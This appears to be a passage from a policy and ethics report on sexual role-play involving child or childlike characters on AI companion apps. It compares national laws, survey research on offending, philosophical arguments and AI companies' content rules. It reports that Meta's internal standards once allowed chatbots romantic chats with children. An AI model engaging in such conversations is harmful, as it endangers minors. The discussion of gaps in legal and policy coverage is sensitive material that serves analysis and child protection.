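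eSafety can seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach in the Federal Court. It doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, or that anyone at the company intended a particular scene. For a large operator, this is probably a more realistic threat than prosecution.

### Canada: private writing and the *Sharpe* exception

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers pictures that show a person who is, or "is depicted as being", under 18 in explicit sexual activity. It also covers written material that advocates or counsels unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18 and, since 2005, written material whose "dominant characteristic" is the description, for a sexual purpose, of such activity. Possession carries up to ten years in prison, and making or distributing the material carries up to 14. Since October 2025 the Code has used the term "child sexual abuse and exploitation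 material" instead of "child pornography".

The leading Canadian case is *R v Sharpe* (2001). John Robin Sharpe, who had photographs and stories he had written, argued that the ban on possessing child pornography violated his freedom of expression. The Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld the ban. It held that "person" includes imaginary people, because explicit material can be harmful whether or not it shows an actual child, and that courts should judge a picture by how a reasonable observer would perceive it.

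But the Court also made an exception for private work. A person may make and keep written or visual material, such as a diary or a drawing, if they created it alone, keep it solely for their own use and show it to nobody. The Court thought that punishing people for such work came too close to punishing thought and did little more to protect children.

At Sharpe's later trial, the judge convicted him over photographs but acquitted him over his stories, finding that they had artistic merit and did not advocate crime. Parliament responded in 2005 with the broader rule on writing, and replaced the defence of artistic merit with a stricter one. The defence now applies only if the accused's act has a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and does not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18.

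In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the horror novelist Yvan Godbout and his publisher of charges over a passage about child abuse, and held that the 2005 rules on written material restricted expression too much. Courts in other provinces don't have to follow that ruling.

For sexual role-play, the most important question is whether a chat can qualify for the *Sharpe* exception. A person who types a story into a word processor has clearly created it alone. With a companion app, a company's model writes half of the text and the company stores it, so the user has not created or kept it alone in the ordinary sense. A user who runs a model on their own computer has a better case, because a court might regard the model as a writing tool. *Sharpe* was decided two decades before such tools existed, and its wording could support either answer.

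The "dominant characteristic" rule also gives users some protection. A long drama with one sexual scene may fall outside the offence, depending on whether the court considers the whole conversation or only that scene.

### The European Union: a minimum rule for images

The EU's main law on the subject, Directive 2011/93, sets a minimum standard for member states. Its definition covers visual depictions of real children, of people who appear to be children, and "realistic images" of children who may not exist. It does not cover written fiction, and it probably does not cover cartoons that nobody could mistake for reality.

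Member states can exempt two kinds of case. In the first, the performer looked like a child but was an adult. In the second, a person produces realistic images and keeps them solely for private use, provided there is no risk of dissemination and the person did not make them using pornographic material showing real or apparent children. An AI image might fail that last condition if the generator's training data included abuse images, though the directive's drafters almost certainly did not have this in mind.

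In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would clarify its coverage of AI-generated images and extend it to instructions for committing abuse. The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2025, would also criminalize AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offences. Neither text would create a general offence for written sexual fiction.

Individual countries can go further, as Germany does. Section 184b of its Criminal Code covers pornographic content about children under 14 in any form, including writing. Distributing purely fictional content carries three months to five years in prison. Possession is an offence only if the content shows a real or realistic event, so keeping an obviously fictional story is not an offence under this section.

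### Japan: real children and obscene material

Japan's 1999 law on child prostitution and child pornography defines a child as a person under 18. It defines child pornography as photographs, electronic records and other media that depict a child's body or sexual conduct in a visible form, so it does not cover text. Since 2014 the law has also prohibited possessing child pornography to satisfy one's sexual interest, punishable by up to one year in prison. Legislators considered a clause requiring the government to study the effects of manga and animation, but removed it after artists and publishers objected.

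Under Japanese law, child pornography must depict a real child, so an invented character does not qualify. A drawing or generated picture can qualify if it depicts a real child. In January 2020, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics based on photographs of actual girls.

Article 175 of the Penal Code separately prohibits distributing or publicly displaying obscene writing, pictures and electronic records, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The offence does not depend on the characters' ages, and private possession is lawful. An operator that sends users obscene text or images could violate Article 175, although the law developed around publishers and video sellers, while the user who receives them would normally commit no offence.

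### The same scene in five countries

The table shows an adult user's liability under these laws for a private, sexually explicit role-play on a hosted companion app. The law can be stricter for an operator or card author. "UK" means England and Wales. A cell marked "if obscene" or "if offensive" means that a court would have to apply that country's test to the particular scene.

The countries' laws differ most on written text. When a text scene involves an implied minor, a user in Australia commits a serious offence if the scene is offensive, while a user in Japan commits no offence. The laws are most alike on pictures of a real child. The entries for text in Britain and Canada, and for adult characters in Australia, are predictions, because the courts have not settled the law on those points.

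| Situation | United States | UK | Australia | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated child, text | Possible offence if obscene | Possible offence of sending an obscene message | Offence if offensive | Offence if sexual description dominates; private exception uncertain | No offence |
| Stated child, images | Offence to receive if obscene; a defence for keeping them at home | Offence if the picture gives the impression of a child | Offence if offensive | Offence; private exception uncertain | No offence |
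| Implied minor, text | Same as for a stated child | Same as for a stated child | Offence if offensive | Probably the same as for a stated child | No offence |
| Implied minor, images | Same, if jurors see a minor | Offence if the picture gives the impression of a child | Offence if the figure appears under 18 and the image is offensive | Offence if a reasonable observer sees someone under 18 | No offence |
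| Childlike adult or age play, text | Lawful unless obscene | Weaker case for the same message offence | Possible offence after *Mastrosa* | Probably lawful if the character is clearly an adult | No offence |
| Childlike adult or age play, images | Lawful unless obscene | Offence if the figure looks like a child, or in some realistic images of adults posing as under 16 | Offence if the figure appears under 18 and the image is offensive | Offence if a reasonable observer sees someone under 18 | No offence |
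| Modelled on a real child, text | Possible offence if obscene | Stronger case for the same message offence | Offence if offensive | Same as for a stated child | No child pornography offence |
| Modelled on a real child, images | Usually child pornography if the child is identifiable | Offence | Offence if offensive | Offence | Offence if the image depicts the actual child |

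## Reasons for prohibiting role-play that involves no real child

No study has shown that sexual role-play with an invented child makes a person more or less likely to abuse a real one. Most of the relevant research concerns images or dolls, and nearly all of it relies on self-reports in anonymous surveys. This evidence is a poor basis for imprisoning someone over a private chat, but a company needs less evidence to decide what its own model will write. Some of the arguments for prohibition also apply more directly to the company than to the user.

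### Whether role-play leads to abuse

McGlynn and colleagues argue that role-playing abuse lets users rehearse it, desensitizes them and makes real abuse seem less serious. If so, people who role-play abuse should become more willing to offend over time than similar people who don't. Nobody seems to have tested this. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six were about Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

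Theory is also inconclusive. In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) apply psychologist Michael Seto's model to fictional material, including written stories. In Seto's model, people offend when a motive, such as sexual interest in children, coincides with something that makes it easier to act on, such as an antisocial personality or access to a child. Fiction could strengthen the motive and encourage beliefs that excuse abuse. It could also provide an outlet and spare people from trying to suppress their thoughts, an effort that some say makes them feel more at risk of offending.

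A chatbot differs from a story in that the character responds to the user. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, note that a childlike robot that appeared to consent might persuade its owner that real children can consent. This concern readily applies to chatbots, since models trained to please users tend to go along with whatever story the user starts. It is probably the most plausible version of the argument that role-play serves as rehearsal for abuse. Researchers could test it by measuring users' beliefs about children and consent before and after several months of use.

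The closest evidence on chatbots comes from a conference poster by Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin (2025), *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same*. They surveyed members of a darknet forum for people attracted to children, which users reach through anonymizing software. The table compares members who said they viewed only fictional sexual material about children with those who also viewed material showing real children.

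| Self-reported behaviour | Fictional material only (1,196 people) | Fictional and real material (1,807 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child, including role-play and AI characters | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Offline sexual contact with a real child | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |

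Role-play was equally common in both groups, although one group reported far more abuse. If role-play strongly pushed people towards real material, it should have been more common among people who viewed that material. But role-play could lead some people to real material and satisfy others, and these effects could cancel out. The poster also doesn't compare people who role-play with people who don't, which would be a more direct test.

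Nearly everyone who viewed real material also viewed fiction. This could be because fiction is a gateway, or because people with a strong sexual interest in children look at everything available. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Even among people who viewed only fiction, about a fifth gave an answer above the lowest possible when asked how inclined they were to have sexual contact with a child.

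*Preventing child sexual abuse material offending* (Babchishin, Quinten and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same survey. The forum's moderators allowed the researchers to post a link, and 3,143 of the 4,454 responses passed checks for honesty, attention and consistency. These checks can catch careless answers but not consistent lies. Members of such a forum also differ greatly from the average user of a companion app.

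Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, surveyed people attracted to children in two studies, with 265 and 733 participants. In the larger study, those who used fictional material about children reported more willingness to offend, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Participants with more permissive attitudes towards sex between adults and children still reported greater willingness, while those who were more sexually satisfied reported less.

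This result is evidence against a simple causal explanation, but it doesn't rule out harm. If fiction makes people more willing to offend by making their attitudes more permissive, adjusting for attitudes would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. They would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether the attitudes or the fiction came first.

Criminal records show the order of detected offences, though only for real material. *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* (Babchishin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined 85 men who had committed two separate sexual offences, at least one involving abuse images. Ten had escalated from an image offence to a contact offence, which was the least common pattern. Thirty-five had gone the other way, and 40 had committed a second image offence. The study can't be used to estimate how likely escalation is, because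 it left out men who offended only once, and the first offence on record may not be the first one committed.

In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, a 2026 interview study, offenders commonly described becoming desensitized and looking for more extreme material. The escalation they reported began with legal adult pornography, so anyone who treats their accounts as sufficient reason to prohibit fiction about children has to explain why they are not also a reason to prohibit adult pornography.

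Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) draws on a much larger group. The Finnish organization, whose project Ofcom sponsored, showed its survey only to people who searched for abuse material through a darknet search engine. In Soloveva's presentation of the results, three in ten of the 20,592 respondents had viewed AI-generated abuse images, and some called them a gateway to worse. The survey would have missed anyone who found fiction sufficient and never searched for abuse material, so any respondents who had used fiction had not found it enough.

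It is reasonable to fear that AI-generated abuse images increase the risk of contact offending, but this has not yet been established. The Internet Watch Foundation nevertheless presents it as fact. Whether text increases the risk is even less certain.

### Whether role-play prevents abuse

The substitution argument is that some people will use fiction instead of abusing a child or viewing images of abuse. Its best-known philosophical defenders are Moen and Sterri, whose *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018) estimates that about 2 percent of adults are primarily attracted to children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) rejects the argument as applied to AI images. It summarizes the argument as the claims that material made without a real child may not be harmful in itself and that an outlet involving no contact with a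 child could prevent some offences.

If the second claim is correct, a prohibition could cause abuse, so the claim needs careful testing. Some people support it by pointing to countries where reported sexual offences fell as pornography became easier to get. *Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024) mentions the Czech Republic, where reports of child sexual abuse declined after pornography became legal. But much else changed there at the same time, and we can't tell from national figures whether the people who used the material were the ones who stopped offending.

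Research on childlike sex dolls provides more direct evidence. Harper and Lievesley recruited 85 men who owned such dolls and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned none. Only 79 of the men answered a questionnaire about hypothetical abuse, scored from 1 to 7, with higher scores showing more interest. Owners averaged 2.14 and non-owners 3.00. Fifteen of 74 owners and 16 of 102 non-owners admitted to actual sexual contact with someone under 16, a difference small enough to be chance.

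The lower scores are consistent with dolls being a safe outlet, but men with less interest in offending might also be more likely to choose a doll. Owners also had a reason to make dolls look harmless. When invited to describe other uses for their dolls, only one owner mentioned preventing offences, although the survey had no direct question about this.

Germany banned childlike dolls in 2021. Desbuleux and Fuss describe interviews with users, most of them affected by that ban, in which a minority said that losing an outlet had raised their risk of offending. These users have the most reason to oppose the law, and they were reporting a higher risk rather than actual offences. Still, legislators should want to know whether such statements are true. Overall, Desbuleux and Fuss found no sign that dolls increase abuse, but all the data came from surveys at a single point in time.

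Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that the case for substitution relies on a bad comparison with drug treatment. A clinic can give a patient a measured dose under supervision, whereas people use AI material alone and in unlimited amounts. They accept that a carefully controlled form of synthetic material might help some individuals, if it did not depict real children or draw on images of them. A companion app lacks such controls, because its operator can't tell which users it might help, has no clinician to supervise them and often earns more when they stay longer.

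Substitution may sometimes happen, but an operator can't honestly defend childlike sexual characters as a form of prevention unless it has evidence from its own users.

### Normalization, grooming and communities

Part of the normalization argument is that the wide availability of sexualized child characters could make abuse seem more acceptable across society, even if no individual user goes on to offend. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a British survey in which 40 percent of adults either thought AI-generated abuse images were legal or were unsure. This shows confusion about the law rather than tolerance of abuse. A better test would compare how attitudes changed in places where such characters became popular and in similar places where they did not.

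The effect of this role-play on public attitudes depends heavily on its visibility. An app that recommends a childlike sexual character to its users presents the character as ordinary entertainment. A conversation that one person writes and deletes can hardly change public attitudes, although it may change that person's.

Grooming is a more concrete harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that offenders use fabricated images to desensitize children or to blackmail them. A user could show a child a role-play transcript for the same purposes, or use a character to practise approaching a child. But most private role-play never reaches a child, and the law can directly punish an approach to a child. McGlynn and colleagues treat practical help with grooming as a separate problem from simulated abuse.

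The argument about communities is that fictional material brings people into contact with others who trade real images. In the darknet survey, knowing someone who possessed real material was among the factors most strongly associated with viewing it, even after Samithamby and colleagues adjusted for sexual interest and attitudes. The causal direction is again unclear, since people who look for real images tend to meet others who have them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite forum posts in which users discussed sharing AI images as a deliberate first step towards real ones.

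This is a reason for concern about sites where, as Graphika found, authors share character cards, hold competitions and take commissions. It hardly applies to a person who talks to a model alone and doesn't know the forums exist.

### Real victims in the training data

The Internet Watch Foundation argues in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (2025) that AI-generated abuse material has victims because some models learned from images of real abuse. This claim has good support for image generators. Researchers found abuse images, which two of the *Anderegg* judges mentioned, in a training dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies that dataset as a source for popular generators such as Stable Diffusion. The dataset's maintainers later removed the links to the images, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that early versions of Stable Diffusion had already learned from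 at least some illegal material.

The claim is much weaker for written role-play. A model trained only on text has not used anyone's photograph. Its data might include victims' accounts or stories that offenders shared, but someone would have to inspect the data to know, because the output alone doesn't prove it. An image model trained on innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine them, and a language model can presumably do the same with words.

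A developer could answer the training-data objection by training on clean data, even if the model could still write exactly the same scene. Anyone who thinks the scene should remain prohibited therefore needs another reason. The objection becomes relevant again when a companion app adds an image generator.

### Whether it is wrong in itself

Many people would object to sexual role-play with a child character even if they knew it would never lead to abuse. Philosophers have tried to explain why.

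*Virtual child pornography* (Levy, 2002) reviews the evidence that virtual material harms children and finds it inconclusive at best. Levy objects instead that child pornography, real or virtual, necessarily makes inequality sexually exciting. Levy argues that this contributes to the subordination of women in a society that already treats them as inferior.

Levy's argument doesn't require a child victim or a user who goes on to offend, and it applies to words as easily as to pictures. But it explains the wrong mainly as an injury to women, whereas most people would say that it has something to do with children. It also covers a good deal of fiction about adults, since stories about masters and servants, or bosses and employees, make inequality exciting too. A defender could reply that adults, unlike children, can consent to an unequal relationship. That is a good reply, but it explains the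 wrong mostly by the child's inability to consent rather than by inequality.

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck published a puzzle called the gamer's dilemma. Many people think it is permissible for a player to make a character commit murder in a computer game, because no real person dies. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explains that the same reasoning would seem to permit a player to make a character molest a child, which most of these people find abhorrent. They must either identify a moral difference between the two acts or change their mind about one of them.

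One possible difference between virtual murder and virtual child abuse is the player's motive. A person who enjoys virtual murder may just like winning, while a person who enjoys virtual child abuse presumably takes pleasure in the idea of real abuse. This seems right about many cases, but it makes the wrong depend on what is in the player's mind, so a private daydream would be just as wrong.

IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* describes Christopher Bartel's argument that virtual child abuse differs morally from virtual murder because it is an instance of child pornography. Bartel then needs to explain what is wrong with child pornography when no child took part in making it, and Levy's account of inequality is one way to do so. The argument depends on that explanation and works best for explicit scenes.

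In *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015), Rami Ali questions the intuition that virtual murder is permissible but virtual child abuse is not. Ali concludes that either can be permissible or impermissible, depending on the context in which a game presents it. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that simulating a wrong is wrong whatever its effects, and accepts that virtual murder is therefore wrong too. Few players of violent games are likely to agree.

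In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022), Thomas Montefiore and Paul Formosa sort replies to the dilemma into those that find a moral difference between virtual murder and virtual child molestation and those that reject the intuitions that the first is permissible and the second is not. In a thesis of the same title, Montefiore concludes that Ali and others have dissolved the broad dilemma but that a sufficiently narrow version survives, then asks whether the reactions behind the narrow version are moral ones.

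Unlike the usual murder game, sexual role-play on a companion app generally has no score or opponent, and sexual pleasure is often its whole purpose. A fairer comparison would be a chat in which the user tortures a helpless character purely for enjoyment. Many people who like violent games would find that disturbing too. Luck's puzzle therefore gives the user a weaker defence than it first appears to, but a company that allows gruesome violence should still explain to its users why it treats child characters differently.

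### The value of fiction and private thought

Writers have good reasons to depict child abuse in fiction. A novelist may need to show how an abuser gains a family's trust, and a survivor may want to write down what happened. There seems to be no research on how survivors use chatbots for this, so the argument for allowing it rests on the value of the writing rather than on measured benefits. This is a strong argument against banning the subject, but a much weaker one for letting a model play a child in a scene meant to arouse the user. Such scenes can be hard to distinguish from serious writing about abuse in practice, and a crude rule will refuse some survivors.

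Kieserman and colleagues suggest that people may use Character.AI to explore stigmatized interests or fantastical stories in private. They want moderation to protect users while respecting legitimate creative uses, but they doubt that the platform's enforcement adequately handles childlike characters. The case for private exploration is strongest when every character is plainly an adult. Extending it to child characters requires the substitution argument or a right to private thought.

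The right to private thought is the best argument against criminal punishment. More than half of the people whom Lievesley and Harper surveyed fantasized about children daily or almost daily, and no decent legal system could punish them for that alone. Similar reasoning led Canada's Supreme Court to protect private writing in *Sharpe*, though role-play on a company's app is further from pure thought than such writing is.

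### Punishing a user and restricting a product

Because there is little evidence, much depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that anyone who claims AI abuse images are harmless needs extraordinary evidence. Desbuleux and Fuss describe a similar disagreement between two philosophers over childlike dolls. Litska Strikwerda would ban the dolls on moral grounds unless research showed that they protect children. John Danaher favours careful experiment over immediate prohibition, though he accepts that some acts may be wrong enough to restrict on moral grounds alone.

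The state should have to justify making this role-play a crime. A convicted person can lose their liberty, work and family, and a fear that role-play might encourage abuse is not enough to justify that. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of virtual images in 2002. The case for an offence is stronger when someone publishes material, uses it to approach a child or depicts a real one, because other people are then involved. Moral disgust alone is a weak reason to imprison someone for writing private fiction.

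A company is in a different position, because when it declines to write a sexual scene with a child character, the user remains free to write the scene without help. Few people would say that a human ghostwriter violates a client's freedom of expression by turning down the same job. If the company agreed, it would be taking part through its model, often for money, so the claim that the scene is wrong in itself applies to the company at least as much as to the user.

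A company's responsibility grows with its scale. One person's private chat does little to spread the attitudes that worry Levy, but a popular app can offer the same character to millions of people. It can also reach the few users for whom role-play might be dangerous, and the company won't know who they are. The company also controls its training data and library of characters, which users usually don't.

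The main drawback of refusal, implied by Moen and Sterri's argument, is that if role-play keeps some people from offending, a refusal by every major service could put children at risk. A company has to take that possibility seriously, but it has no good evidence that its product has this effect and no way to offer it only to the people it would help. It can refuse the scene and direct the user to confidential help, which at least doesn't depend on an untested theory that fiction prevents offending.

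These reasons are weaker for age play between clearly adult characters, because both can consent within the story and most of the research on offending concerns material about children. Levy's objection to eroticized inequality might still apply, but a company that acted on it consistently would have to prohibit much of the adult role-play it now allows.

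## What companies' written rules forbid and allow

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, bans all erotic chat, including between adult characters. OpenAI has planned to allow erotica for adult users of ChatGPT, and xAI already allows it on Grok. All three forbid sexual content about children. Their usage policies don't mention childlike adult characters, an omission that matters much more at a company that allows sex scenes between adults.

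The companies publish two main kinds of rules. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers and sets out what customers may not do. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the company wants its model to respond. A user who requests a forbidden scene can break the usage policy even if the model refuses. A model can depart from its behaviour document even when the user has done nothing wrong, for example by adding a childlike detail the user didn't request.

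### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "fetishize or sexualize minors, including in fictional settings or via roleplay". It defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of local law, so the ban covers a 16-year-old character even where 16 is the age of consent. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* entry in ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of companies' terms.

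Anthropic's policy doesn't mention childlike adults or age play, but it bans depicting sex acts, content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats. An adult who engages in sexual age play with Claude breaks those rules whether or not the character counts as a minor.

The character's age may still affect the penalty. Anthropic lists warnings, reduced access, suspension and termination as penalties but doesn't match them to particular violations. A reviewer would presumably treat sexualizing a child more seriously than ordinary erotica. The company also accepts that a blocked reply doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy.

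Operators can't relax these rules for their own users. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* requires everyone who builds on the company's models to comply with the policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor some restrictions for government customers, and it lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. It names no similar programme for lawyers or clinicians who handle abuse cases.

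Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character and values, is worded more strictly, but what it covers is less clear. The version published in January 2026 lists generating CSAM among the few things Claude must never do, whatever an operator or user argues. If CSAM has its American legal meaning, that rule covers only visual material, and Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video. The usage policy and Claude's general judgement would then govern written role-play.

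The constitution's absolute rules also apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. A sexual scene with a character stated to be 12 is flagrant, but a scene with an implied minor may not be. Claude therefore still has to work out the facts, even when a rule has no exceptions.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks rules by who can change them. Operators and users can't override the top two levels. "Root" rules apply in every conversation, while OpenAI can vary "system" rules for particular products or groups of users. Below these are operators' instructions, then users' instructions, then defaults that context alone can override.

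The ban on sexual content involving minors is in the top rank of OpenAI's rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that this was the only category OpenAI prohibited completely in the February 2025 edition. The model may translate or summarize other restricted material that a user supplies, but not sexual content involving minors. The ban on erotica is a lower-ranking system rule, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts.

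OpenAI applies the ban to fiction. It reports in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that users have tried to make its model write stories that place minors in sexual situations, and that it bans their accounts.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are less direct about invented characters. The version in force since November 20, 2026 forbids sexualizing anyone under 18 but doesn't say whether this includes fictional people. A separate item bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean role-play about minors or role-play by them. In 2025 this item was in the same list as CSAM and grooming, but OpenAI has since moved it under teenagers' use of its products, which favours the second reading. The move gives adults little basis for arguing that fiction is allowed, because OpenAI still forbids sexualizing children and has publicly applied that rule to stories.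 OpenAI could remove the remaining doubt by adding the word "fictional". The policies have no rule on childlike adults or age play.

The penalties became more gradual in late 2026. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it banned any user who tried to generate CSAM or other sexually exploitative material about children. If the user had reached the model through another company's app, OpenAI notified the app's operator and gave it a chance to ban the user. OpenAI banned operators that failed to fix a persistent problem.

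On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT will warn them, remove the conversation and pause their account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Specialist support stays available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

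OpenAI took advice on its new approach from Protect Children and Caoilte Ó Ciardha, who has criticized the idea that AI abuse material can be a safe substitute. The approach makes sense if some users would accept help when a product offers it at the right moment. However, Newsroom America describes the warnings as a response to people looking for abusive material, so it is unclear whether someone who asks for sexual fiction about a child now gets a warning or is still banned immediately.

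Users can appeal penalties. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", and it doesn't list any that it would never waive.

### Google, xAI, Meta, Character.AI and open models

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation and content made for sexual gratification. Neither clause mentions fiction. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Developers who use its Gemini models can adjust the filter for sexually explicit content but not the separate block on content that endangers children.

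xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 bans "the sexualization or exploitation of children" and doesn't specify whether invented children count. Anthropic could manage with a rule that short, because its ban on erotica would catch most of what the rule missed. xAI has no such backstop, and it puts some of its guidance on age in Grok's system prompt instead.

Meta's Community Standards, which govern what people post on its platforms, are the most explicit about invented children. Their child sexual exploitation rule covers "non-real depictions with a human likeness", including fictional characters and AI-generated content. As with Australian law, it is unclear whether this wording covers characters that are barely human.

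Character.AI bans all pornographic content and separately bans the sexual exploitation of minors. Its guidelines cover both users' chats and the characters they create. As written, these rules are as strict as Anthropic's, but Kieserman and colleagues found that a card for a character attracted to children had stayed online for months.

The rules for open-weight models range from a full usage policy to no content restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 4 includes a policy that forbids creating content that exploits children, and a user who breaks the licence loses the right to use the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a very permissive licence that doesn't restrict what anyone generates. Its only unusual condition is that very large commercial products must display the model's name.

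The two licences differ less in practice than they appear to, because neither developer can police how people use a model on their own computers. Meta's terms matter mainly for businesses that use Llama openly, since Meta can identify and sue them.

| Company or model | Is fiction covered? | Childlike adults and age play | Who can alter the rule on minors | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, including role-play | Not named, but all erotic chat is banned | No operator or user | Warning, reduced access, suspension or termination |
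| OpenAI | Yes, by its 2025 statement | Not named in the usage policies | No operator or user | Ban, or a warning and 24-hour pause for some attempts |
| Google | Not stated | Not named, but pornography is banned | Google may make exceptions | Possible suspension |
| xAI | Not stated | Not named | No operator or user | Possible suspension |
| Meta's platforms | Yes, if the figure has a human likeness | No specific rule reported | No user | Removal of content, possible loss of account |
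| Character.AI | Rules cover characters and chats | Not named, but pornography is banned | No user | Pop-up; ban or suspension in some cases |
| Llama 4 | Not stated | Not named | Licence binds, but users can alter the model | Loss of the licence |
| Kimi K2 | No content rules | No content rules | No rule to alter | None |

### Meta's internal standards

Published rules are short, and the people who train a model need much more detailed instructions. Reuters obtained Meta's instructions, a document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, and reported on August 14, 2025 that they had allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. The document also allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually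 desirable, which left teenagers with less protection than younger children.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversation with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

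The passages seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake, since many departments had approved them. They concerned children who use the chatbot rather than adults who role-play with child characters, but they show that a company's working rules can contradict its public ones, and that outsiders may learn of this only through a leak.

In September 2025 Business Insider reported on later guidelines that Meta's contractors were using to train and assess its chatbot. These barred romantic role-play if the user was a minor or had asked the AI to play one. They also barred content that would enable, encourage or endorse child sexual abuse, but allowed the chatbot to discuss abuse as a subject.

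The rule about the AI's own character addresses childlike personas better because it applies to adult users too and covers romance as well as explicit sex. A contractor following the new guidelines would have marked as failures the romantic chats with high-school characters that The Wall Street Journal reported in April.

As reported, though, the rule wouldn't cover a scene in which the AI plays an adult and an adult user plays the child. The report also didn't mention any rule for characters who are adults by age but behave like children. The guidelines show how Meta wanted its chatbot to behave, but they aren't evidence of how it behaved afterwards.

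### What changes when a company allows adult erotica

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that, after further delays, the project had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize an August revision of the Model Spec that dealt with teenagers' relationships with the chatbot, false premises and the model's limits, but the summary doesn't mention erotica.

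OpenAI could add an adult mode with little change to the Model Spec. The ban on erotica is a system rule, so OpenAI could lift it for verified adults and leave the root rule on minors as it is. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts".

Allowing adult erotica would make the model's task much harder. A model that refuses all sexual content only has to recognize that a scene is becoming sexual. If two classmates in a story start to undress, it can stop there, whether they are 17 or 19. If the company allows adult erotica, the right reply depends on their ages, which the character card and the story may not mention.

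Suppose that users start 100,000 sexual scenes in a day and that 1,000 of them involve a minor. A model that recognizes 95 percent of those 1,000 scenes, but wrongly treats 2 percent of the adult scenes as involving a minor, would write 50 scenes about minors and refuse 1,980 about adults. A model that reliably refuses all sexual content would write no scenes about minors but would refuse all 99,000 adult scenes.

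If a company tells its model to refuse whenever a character's age is in doubt, fewer sexual scenes about minors will get through, but the model will also turn down more paying adults who ask it to write about adult characters such as a short woman or a university student. A company that earns money from erotica will be under pressure to allow more of these doubtful requests.

Another difficulty with an adult mode is that a character's age may come up only after the model has written a sexual scene, and then all it can do is stop. A model that refuses all erotica avoids this problem because it won't have written the scene.

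OpenAI has described the safeguards for its adult mode mostly in terms of users' ages. This focus is reasonable for protecting teenagers, but it doesn't establish a character's age.

A company that allows adult erotica also needs a written rule on age play. The rule could be based on the character's stated age, be based on how the character behaves, or ban age play altogether. A ban is the easiest to enforce, but it would block some lawful role-play between adults. None of the usage policies in the table specifies which of these approaches applies.

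There is still a reasonable case for an adult mode. Most sexual role-play that adults want doesn't involve children, and users ChatGPT refuses can go to a service with weaker filters. A careful company might therefore do less harm by serving those adults than by turning them away. That depends on how well its model judges age, so the company should measure this before launch.

### Stories, survivors and professional work

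None of these companies bans child characters. Their rules allow a model to write about a ten-year-old detective, a family argument or a school play. They also allow it to write about a first crush or a teenager who is worried about sex, as long as the scene isn't sexual.

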